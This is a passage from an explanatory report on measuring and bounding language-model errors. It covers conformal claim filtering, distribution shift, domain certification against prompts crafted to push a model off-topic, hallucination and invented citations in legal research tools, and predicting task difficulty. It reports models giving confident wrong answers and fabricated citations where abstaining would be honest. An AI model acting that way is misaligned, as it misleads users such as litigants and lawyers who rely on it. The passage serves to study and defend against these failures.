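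Cherian and colleagues use one calculation for all the groups, which may overlap. It starts from another way to find a single cut-off q. Each calibration prompt, with safe cut-off s, adds a penalty:

- 0.9 × (s − q) if q is too low, so that a false claim survives;
- 0.1 × (q − s) if q is higher than it needs to be.

The total penalty is smallest when q is too low for 10% of the prompts, because the heavier penalty on that 10% then balances the lighter one on the other 90%. Cherian and colleagues replace q with a formula such as b₀ + b₁ × (heart disease) + b₂ × (question from a search engine), where each term in brackets is 1 for prompts in that group and 0 for the rest. Minimising the total penalty then balances the penalties within every group, so the cut-off is high enough for 90% of the prompts in each. The calculation also includes the new prompt and allows for every possible value of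 its unknown safe cut-off, which makes the guarantee valid with a limited number of calibration prompts.

Someone still has to name the groups. An engineer who listed buses but not articulated buses would get a guarantee for buses in general, and the error rate for articulated buses could be far higher. Ye and colleagues instead let the cut-off vary continuously with measured features of the prompt, but their guarantee covers only the features they chose. It is also weaker, because their method returns several sampled answers, at least one of which should be right, and the user has to work out which.

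Filters with high guarantees also remove a lot of text. On a set of medical questions, a filter with a 90% target that used Mohri and Hashimoto's score kept only 24% of the claims on average. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by learning the best combination of four scores. The filter still removed most claims on average, because the scores are only weakly related to whether a claim is true.

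Their other remedy is to lower the guarantee when a high one would require deleting too much of the answer. The software chooses a level for each prompt that should preserve at least 70% of the claims, and shows that level to the user. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at the 90% level removed almost all of its answer, while filtering at 63% removed almost nothing. In tests, the stated levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual results well. A patient would know how far to trust the answer, but a 63% guarantee still allows a false claim in more than one answer in three.

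### When the questions get harder

All these guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when they do not. Their method decides whether a model should answer a multiple-choice question or abstain, rather than deleting claims. It was supposed to keep the error rate on answered questions at or below 10% in at least 95% of trials.

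They used 1,172 school science questions and three small open models. The calibration questions were one-third easy, one-third medium and one-third hard, but half of the test questions were hard. To keep the measure of difficulty separate from the threshold under test, they took it from a different model's confidence. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which the error rate exceeded 10%:

| Model | One threshold for all questions | A threshold for each difficulty group |
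|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 7% |

With difficulty measured by each model's own confidence, the single threshold failed in 15% to 47% of trials. Many of these failures were small. In the 47% case, the average error rate was 9.9%, so results fell on both sides of the limit.

In a separate test without any change in the mix, Salem and colleagues compared a single threshold with a more elaborate method that sets thresholds for the whole set and for each difficulty group. Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the questions with the single threshold and 48% with the more elaborate method. The single threshold exceeded the 10% error budget in 11% of 500 trials, which Salem and colleagues attribute to the small calibration set, while the more elaborate method never exceeded it. But the more elaborate method's error rate was only 1.8%, compared with 7.0%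 for the single threshold, so it rejected many questions that the budget would have allowed.

With the single threshold at its usual setting, the error rate in the worst-off group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials. They then tightened that threshold until the model answered the same share of questions as it did with group thresholds. In five of six comparisons, this protected the worst-off group about as well as group thresholds did. Most of the improvement from group thresholds therefore came from answering fewer questions. Group thresholds are still useful, because an operator with only a single threshold would not know how far to tighten it. But they help only if the operator can recognise a hard question before the model answers it, and researchers are still trying to predict difficulty from features of the task.

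Changing the instructions can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating with the new instructions lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. They estimate that a few hundred checked examples are enough to recalibrate. With only 25, no threshold can be approved, because even if all 25 answers are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is still about 11%.

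Accurate models benefit most from these methods. On a harder set of questions, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B gave wrong answers more than 56% of the time. No useful threshold could bring that below 10%, so both models abstained from every question. Frontier models are far more accurate than these small ones and would answer more, but they would still need recalibration when the questions or instructions change.

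### When the claims come from another model

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the deletion of claims itself. They gave each model a reference text with enough information to answer the question, as a perfect search tool would, and then filtered the answer. The tasks were biographies, competition mathematics and questions people typed into a search engine.

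The filter was calibrated either on 50 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto, with claims that GPT-4 had written and people had checked, or on 50 answers from the model under test. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest in mathematics. Some ways of scoring claims worked for one model, but they made the filter delete many true claims and worked less well for other models. An operator who switches to a new model should therefore recalibrate the filter, even if the users and their questions are the same.

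Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones that a language model judged it might have produced itself. The share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply. This test is harsher than ordinary use because the planted claims were meant to mislead the scoring software. When they planted the same proportion of false claims in the calibration answers, the filter met its target again but left many more answers empty. When they planted too few, the filter still fell far short of its target.

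Since an empty answer counts as correct, a filter can meet its target and be nearly useless. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of answers that still contain something after filtering and the share that still contain enough to answer the question. They also found that a small program that checks whether the reference text supports a claim did as well as large language models, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

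### Correcting for a shift

An operator who knows how the new prompts differ from the calibration prompts can adjust the calibration for the difference. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the calibration prompts that look most like the new ones. The method converts all the prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. If the two sets are the same size, a calibration prompt that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25. The cut-off is then roughly the weighted 90th percentile, with some extra caution when a few calibration prompts carry most of the weight.

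Lin and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions with six options. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, using 16 open models such as Llama 2. The lists of options were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Without the correction, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. The correction raised the median result for every model and helped most where the shortfall had been largest, but it made the lists longer and did not remove every shortfall.

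The operator needs only a batch of the new prompts, without their correct answers. But the guarantee falls below 90%, and the shortfall depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects. Nobody can measure the shortfall without the correct answers. It is small if prompts with similar meanings get similar scores, which is another version of the assumption that neighbouring inputs behave alike. Lin and colleagues have not yet extended the method to free text.

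Wang and colleagues deal with a narrower case, in which the kinds of prompt stay the same and only their proportions change. A classifier estimates which kind each new prompt belongs to, and the cut-off adapts to the estimate. For a prompt that is 70% likely to be hard and 30% likely to be easy, the method picks the cut-off q at which

0.7 × (share of hard calibration cases that are safe at q) + 0.3 × (share of easy ones) ≥ 0.9.

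The proofs require a classifier whose estimates are perfect, or at least right on average for every mix of prompts the system might receive. The method brought results closer to the target in tests on images and on detecting hallucinations in short answers. It does not protect against errors on kinds of prompts missing from the calibration data, such as questions about a new drug or a new type of contract.

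### Keeping a model on its subject

An operator could also try to keep a model on its assigned subject. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits the chance of off-topic text whatever the user types, including prompts designed to trick the model. Conformal filtering offers no such protection, because its error bound assumes that new prompts come from the same population as past ones, and prompts invented to trick the model do not.

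The method pairs the main model with a much smaller guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer y to a prompt x, and the software compares two probabilities. L(y|x) is the probability with which the main model produces that answer to that prompt. G(y) is the probability with which the guide would produce the same text without any prompt. The software accepts the answer only if

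L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where N is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and k sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system abstains.

The bound follows directly. In any one attempt, the system gives answer y with probability L(y|x) if y passes the test, and never if it fails. Either way the probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and T attempts can multiply it by no more than T:

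probability of giving answer y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The user's prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit. The effect on two answers of 20 tokens, with k = 5 and one attempt, might look like this (the guide's probabilities are illustrative):

| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's average probability per token | 1/8 | 1/1,024 |
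| G(y) | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Limit on the probability of the answer | 2⁴⁰, so no restriction | 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰ |

The limit applies to each text, not to off-topic answers as a whole. A billion off-topic texts could each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and together have a 10% chance of appearing. Nobody can list every off-topic text, so Emde and colleagues certify the system against a finite sample and report the highest limit among those texts. Their certificate is good evidence that the system resists certain off-topic answers, but it does not bound the total chance of an off-topic answer.

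The tests used medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and unrelated general-knowledge questions as the off-topic sample. Without a certificate, the model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. In the certified versions, a question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and the software accepted the correct written answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ for each off-topic text, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. Stricter limits made the software reject more good medical answers along with the off-topic ones.

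The certificate does not make medical answers more accurate, and the model had already chosen the wrong option for 26.6% of the questions. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the guide will usually fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure". The guide also ignores the prompt, so it can accept a reply that fits the subject but not the question. In their example, a tax adviser may say "Once a year" when asked how often to file a tax report, but the same words could pass when someone asks how often to shower. Training the main model to repeat the question in its answer would help with the shower question, but a wrong dose of the right drug would still pass.

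## Legal research tools: what measured hallucination rates say about one field

An operator who wants a separate guarantee for each group of requests might group them by profession and begin with law. American lawyers argue largely from precedent, so they have to find earlier court decisions, work out what each one decided and check that no later court has overturned it. Researchers have tested language models on these tasks in detail, and the error rates they measured within law range from almost zero to 100%.

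### Case law from memory

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on questions about real federal cases, which the models answered from memory. The sample included 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the 13 courts of appeals and the 94 district courts, where most cases begin. All four models are now obsolete, so the figures show how errors were distributed in 2023, not how often current models fail.

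The researchers set 14 tasks. The easiest asked whether a case existed, which court decided it or who wrote the opinion. Others asked for a quotation, or whether the court had upheld the decision under appeal. The hardest included stating a case's holding, which is the legal rule it stands for. For nine tasks, the researchers compared the answers with existing records. For the other five, they asked each question twice with some randomness switched on, and counted a hallucination if the answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but a model can make the same mistake twice, so this method gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

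On the tasks with recorded answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with the other two models in between. The models did little better than random guessing when asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed. GPT-4 gave contradictory answers about the central holding in at least 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases.

Overall, the models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts, although most litigants never get beyond the lower courts. Among Supreme Court cases, errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply for the most prominent tenth of cases, as measured by citations. This fits the theory that models make more errors about facts that are rare in their training data.

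The pattern across the courts of appeals was less predictable. The models did well on the circuits that include New York and California but did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A lawyer predicting the models' weak areas would probably have left that circuit out.

Small changes to the prompt also mattered. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its hallucination rate was 0%. When they put three sample questions and answers before the same request, the rate was 100%. The model presumably declined to answer in the first case, which they counted as not hallucinating. Overall, hallucination rates differed little between the two kinds of prompt, so a tester who looked only at the average would have missed this effect.

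### Questions with a false premise

A user may also ask about something that never happened. ChatGPT once produced a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority. Dahl and colleagues tested this by asking about dissents that judges had not written and the years in which courts had overruled cases that were still in force. The table gives the share of questions in which each model went along with the premise:

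| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, courts of appeals | False overruling, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Llama 2 appears to do very well on questions with false premises, but it often rejected the premise by claiming that the case or judge did not exist. When the prompt included sample questions, it also answered wrongly every time the researchers asked whether a real case existed. A test with only false-premise questions would have ranked Llama 2 first, although it was the least accurate model.

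People without lawyers are probably the most exposed to this kind of error. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they often describe their claims in everyday terms or start from popular misconceptions, and that a model may build its answer on the mistake. The paper calls this plausible but does not measure it.

### Commercial tools that search real documents

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market for legal databases. In 2023 and early 2024, both released AI tools that search the company's own collection and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) ran the first preregistered test of such tools, fixing and registering the questions before running them.

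They wrote or collected 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 on law that varies by place or had recently changed, 30 on simple facts about cases and 22 with a false premise. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals, and correct answers without citations for their key claims, counted as incomplete. The last column below is calculated from the others:

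| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4, which had no search tool, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate matches Lexis+ AI's when calculated over all questions, and Westlaw's when calculated over only complete answers. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

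Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions about particular places and times, but they were high for general research too. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, the reverse of what the earlier study might suggest. One of these questions involved a pedestrian charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. GPT-4 often corrected such premises without a search tool, so the kind of premise probably mattered. An invented dissent is harder to spot than a theft of sunlight because it sounds plausible to anyone who does not know the case. The scoring was also more generous on these questions, where a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct. There were only 22 of them, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with an error rate of up to about 13%.

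The tools failed for different reasons. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. For example, it used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term, to answer a question about the "moral wrong doctrine". Westlaw's search results often seemed relevant, but faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. In one, it presented a statement by the defendant as the court's view.

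### What the vendors had promised

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that searching real documents reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The companies were partly using "hallucination" in a narrower sense. LexisNexis meant that each link leads to a real document. When it released a second version of its tool, it said it had promised this, not perfection.

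Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could then link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and still count as free of hallucinations. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real opinion by another judge. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because the user has to read the source to notice them.

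Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool and granted access only after the researchers released their first results. Those results covered Ask Practical Law AI, which could not answer many of the questions because it searches only the company's own practice guides. The researchers note that the company marketed the guides for general legal research. When they later tested the main tool, it answered more questions than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often.

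The 202 questions were deliberately challenging, and the researchers accept that they do not represent what lawyers ask. The study tested whether the hallucination problem had been solved, not how often it occurs in practice. Only the vendors know the real mix of questions. The measured error rate also depends partly on who graded the answers. A fourth person re-graded 48 of them without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85% of those grades.

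### Where rates stand in 2026

Those tests are more than two years old, but people still quote them as current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says in the present tense that legal tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) calls the same range a rate of false citations, although the original definition covered any false statement. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

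The closest thing to a successor is *VLAIR* (2025), a study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about American law. An accurate answer had to be substantively correct and contain no incorrect elements. LawSites (2025) reported that the four AI products finished within four points of one another overall. Alexi says in its own press release that it scored 80% for accuracy, against 71% for the lawyers. If those figures are right, about one in five of Alexi's answers and nearly three in ten of the lawyers' fell short.

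The market leaders are missing from the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published average will tend to be too high. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the tools struggled with questions involving the law of several jurisdictions.

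Tests that count only citations give mixed results. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and measured the share of hallucinated citations. The rate no longer fell consistently from one generation to the next, and GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since released newer models.

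*NitiBench+* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every cited section against a collection of statutes. The best models almost never invented a section, even without a search tool. With one, all 13 proprietary models had invention rates at or near zero. Several small open models still invented up to 24% of the sections they cited, because they rarely or never used the tool. The test checks only whether a cited section exists, so a model could still describe a real section incorrectly.

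Hallucination rates also vary with the kind of source cited. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and other models, and an annotator checked every mention of a law or precedent. Hallucinations made up 66.9% of the mentions of precedents and 14.8% of the mentions of laws. Models made fewer such errors when the prompt included the text of the law.

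There is good evidence that leading models with a search tool can avoid inventing statutes almost entirely, at least in one country. There is much less evidence about whether the sources they cite support their answers. Public results also don't show how the current Lexis and Westlaw tools would do on the 2024 questions.

### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of rulings about such filings. In a typical entry, from May 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over one invented case.

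The list contained 129 cases in spring 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and about 712 at the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 12 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to a vendor's blog (Vaquill, 2026). Judges have made the same mistake in their own orders (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026).

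These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody has counted how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were a million, 2,184 cases would be about one in 460. If there were 100 million, they would be about one in 46,000. The count is also the product of several things:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share with an invented citation × share of those that the filer fails to correct × share of those that lead to a court decision

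The number of recorded cases roughly tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. Even if the models improved over that period, the count could have risen because more people used AI, because they checked less carefully or because judges looked harder. The database also omits invented citations that lawyers caught before filing or that courts missed. The recorded cases do show that lawyers cannot be relied on to catch every invented citation, which matters for any safety case that depends on human review.

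### One tool, several rates

Even a complete count of uses would not produce a single rate for law. The same version of GPT-4 in *Large Legal Fictions* would have had any of these six rates, depending on which cases people asked about and what the tester counted as an error:

| What counts as an error | 90% Supreme Court cases, 10% district court cases | 10% Supreme Court cases, 90% district court cases |
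|---|---|---|
| Naming the wrong court | 8% | 75% |
| Naming the wrong author of the opinion | 81% | 91% |
| Failing to recognise that a real case exists | 17% | 6% |

The figures combine the rates that Dahl and colleagues measured for each court, using prompts that included sample questions. The first row varies so much because a Supreme Court case's citation reveals which court decided it, whereas a district court case could come from any of 94 courts. A low rate in the last row is not evidence of knowledge, because models tended to say that any case existed, real or not.

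The hallucination rate in law is undefined until someone specifies the mix of questions and what counts as an error. A vendor who promised a rate below 5% for legal research would have to state both, and a law firm whose lawyers asked different questions could not rely on the promise.

### Parts of legal work that could support a limit

Some narrower claims are much easier to bound, because software can compare them with a record:

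| Claim in an answer | What can check it | Could an operator state a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case or statute exists | A database of cases and statutes | Yes, where the database is complete |
| The quoted words appear in the source | The text of the source | Yes |
| The court, date and author are correct | The case record | Yes |
| The case is still good law | A service that tracks later decisions | Partly: a court may overrule one point and leave the rest |
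| The source supports the claim | A lawyer who reads it | Only by having experts check a sample |
| The conclusion is right | Expert judgement | Rarely: some legal questions have no settled answer |

An operator could build a complete operating envelope for citations. The written condition would name the jurisdictions and dates that the database covers. The software would look up every citation and remove or flag any that it could not find. If a random sample of 3,000 citations that passed this check all proved real, the 3/n rule would support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 passing citations is invented. This limit would depend mainly on the database and the matching software, so it might hold better than most limits when the language model changes.

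*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* examined checks of citations against a network of citations taken from court decisions, and found that the reported hallucination rate depended on how much of the law the network covered. When coverage is dense, a failed check is strong evidence that a citation is invented, but the check still misses many errors. The paper concludes that nobody should report the result as a hallucination rate or use it to rank systems. *NitiBench+* leaves out citations that its collection of statutes cannot settle, but a working product would have to pass those to a person.

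Courts are starting to require more than that cited cases exist. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas has proposed making anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Software can check the citations and quotations, but a lawyer has to read the case to check the holding, since a real citation can accompany a false account of the case. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gives the examples of crediting a legal standard to the wrong case and overstating what a statute permits.

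A citation check also misses claims that have no citation. In 2024, Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software was suppressing citations to cases that carried a warning flag, which would have removed the user's best clue that the rule was out of date.

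## Task difficulty: whether anyone can predict where a model will fail

Because a model's error rate in a profession depends heavily on the mix of questions, an operator might set limits by difficulty instead. The model would answer requests below a certain difficulty, and a person would handle the rest. This works only if the model makes no errors below that level and the operator can measure difficulty before the model answers.

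### The search for an error-free region

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a region in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, 2024). Ten came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project.

The researchers set five kinds of task and asked people, mostly non-experts, how hard the tasks seemed. They then chose a measure of difficulty for each kind and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail:

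| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | How often a digit is carried | 24,427 + 7,120 | 35 |
| Anagrams | Number of letters | "efe" (fee) | 18 |
| Geography | How little known the city is | The most populous city within 27 km of Toronto | 92 |
| Science | Human ratings | Missing reagents in a graduate-level chemistry question | 99.97 |
| Changing a text | Length and amount of editing | Extracting the domain from an email address | 39 |

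Each model received every task in 15 natural wordings. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so human expectations were a useful guide on average. But the models also failed on very easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks. The one exception was that GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

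These failures matter because people expect a model that can do a hard task to do easier ones too. Someone who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers will trust it to add 3913 and 92. Zhou and colleagues describe models that get this sum right when the user writes "3913 + 92 =" but wrong when the prompt is "Add 3913 and 92".

### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

The researchers also found no model that always declined to answer questions that were too hard for it, which would have made it safe at the hard end of the scale. Newer models abstained less than older ones, and GPT-4 hardly ever did. As questions got harder, abstentions rarely increased faster than wrong answers.

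The early models were not necessarily more cautious. They had learned only to continue a passage, so much of what the researchers counted as avoidance was text that did not answer the question. But users can see that such text is not an answer, while they can't tell that a plausible number is wrong just by reading it.

In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On other questions they often accepted wrong answers, even when they could recognise the question as hard. Experts working in their own field might do better.

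All 32 models are now obsolete, and the study left out systems that use tools or elaborate reasoning techniques. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published dozens of examples of the same problems in four later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples, which they call anecdotal, show that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

### Errors that remain in cleaned benchmarks

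By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on older tests of school mathematics. Many developers blamed the remaining 5% on mistakes in the tests and moved on to harder tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether mistakes in the tests explained the remaining errors.

Researchers gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model had apparently got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one that began with ten stalls of cows and later referred to twenty. They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 86 of 250 from a reading test. On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8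 to 4.3, so most of the apparent failures there were faults in the test.

The other failures were real. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to identify "it" as the coffee. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best overall score, but it missed 2 of the 274 remaining GSM8K problems and 5 of 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to.

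On the simplest mathematics, however, o1 made no errors in 694 questions from four sets. By the 3/n rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.43%, or about one in 230. Models may therefore be error-free on some narrow tasks, but a test of this size cannot establish that for high-stakes work. The cleaned questions are also clearer than many that real users ask.

Some errors followed patterns that nobody would have guessed from the difficulty of the question:

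- When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. Some other models had no trouble with these questions.
- When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 pupils need, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737 and then rounded it up to 738. It made this mistake in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors.

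A person would find the bus problem equally easy whether or not the answer was prime, so an engineer who sorted problems by human difficulty would miss this weakness, as one would expect from Ryan and McDermid's objection to human-written limits.

More encouragingly, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in two hard areas: revising a probability in light of new evidence, and subjects where the science is still changing. An operator could specify both areas and send questions in them to a specialist. But the paper warns against equating success on a limited multiple-choice test with clinical reliability.

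### Small changes in the instructions

A request can also become harder for a model without seeming harder to a person. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 541 requests with requirements that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. Each request had nine variants. Three reworded it, three added a compatible extra instruction, and three changed a detail such as the number of words or set a similar task. The software did not check the extra instructions, but it checked each changed detail against its new value. A model passed only if it succeeded on the original request and all nine variants.

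The last column below is the ordinary accuracy raised to the tenth power, which is roughly how often a model would pass all ten if its failures were independent.

| Model and type of instruction | Ordinary accuracy | Passed all ten | All ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all types | 95.9% | 78.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5, number of words | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, number of words | 83.1% | 40.0% | 16% |
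| GPT-5, reply in capital letters | 80.4% | 44.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, reply in capital letters | 69.2% | 12.0% | 3% |

Requiring ten passes lowers the score of any imperfect model, and a user who sends one request still gets close to the ordinary accuracy. But the models passed all ten more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so the failures were concentrated on particular requests. Rewording a failed request therefore helps less than the ordinary accuracy suggests, because the new version is more likely than average to fail too.

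Rewording alone lowered pass rates less than the other changes did. For 90.4% of requests, GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings. But when Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in steps of ten, raising it from "at most 600" to "at most 610" made the small model Qwen3-8B fail many requests.

Rewording can also change factual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the short questions in SimpleQA correctly in their original wording, but it answered only 25.0% of the questions correctly in every paraphrase.

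An operator does not need to predict when a model will break format instructions, because software can check several attempts, for example by counting words, and keep one that complies. Given three attempts per request and a perfect checker, the small model Qwen3-4B passed all ten variants more often than Llama-3.3-70B, the study's best open model, did with one. Dong and colleagues caution that this method is harder to use where no such checker exists, as with most factual claims.

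### Errors late in long answers

The position of a claim within an answer may also affect whether it is true. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that larger models are less reliable because their errors multiply faster as an answer goes on. He tested open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The table shows the smallest and largest Qwen3 models on one set of questions that call for long answers, with the last column calculated from the other two:

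| Model | False claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | about 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | about 28% |

The larger model's error rate grew proportionally faster over the course of the answer, but it was far lower than the smaller model's at both the start and the end. These figures therefore do not show that bigger models are less reliable. The growth also did not consistently increase with model size, since it was lower for the 14-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion one on two of the three question sets. The results come from one author and have not been shown to hold for much larger commercial models.

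If errors become more common later in an answer, an error rate measured on short answers will understate the error rate for long ones. Length is easy to measure and restrict, so an operator could include a maximum answer length in the operating envelope and test the model at that length.

### Measuring demands and abilities

Most conditions that affect whether a model's output is true are harder to measure than length. A developer writing limits for the maintenance assistant described earlier had no unit for task difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of units called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

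ADeLe rates each task on 18 scales, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because many easy steps can add up to a hard task. If a model gets each addition right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten out of ten right only about 90% of the time.

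A language model assigns the levels by following written rules, which people can also apply. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and tested 15 models on them. Each model's results give it an ability level on the same scales, so an engineer can compare the model's levels with those of a new task.

Consider a logic puzzle that gives four statements about groups, including "all A are B" and "no C are D", and asks how group A relates to group E. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it might require level 4 in logical reasoning and level 0 in understanding other people's minds. The other values below are illustrative:

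| Scale | Level the puzzle requires | Model's ability | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 3 | No |
| Understanding other people's minds | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Amount of work | 1 | 4 | Yes |

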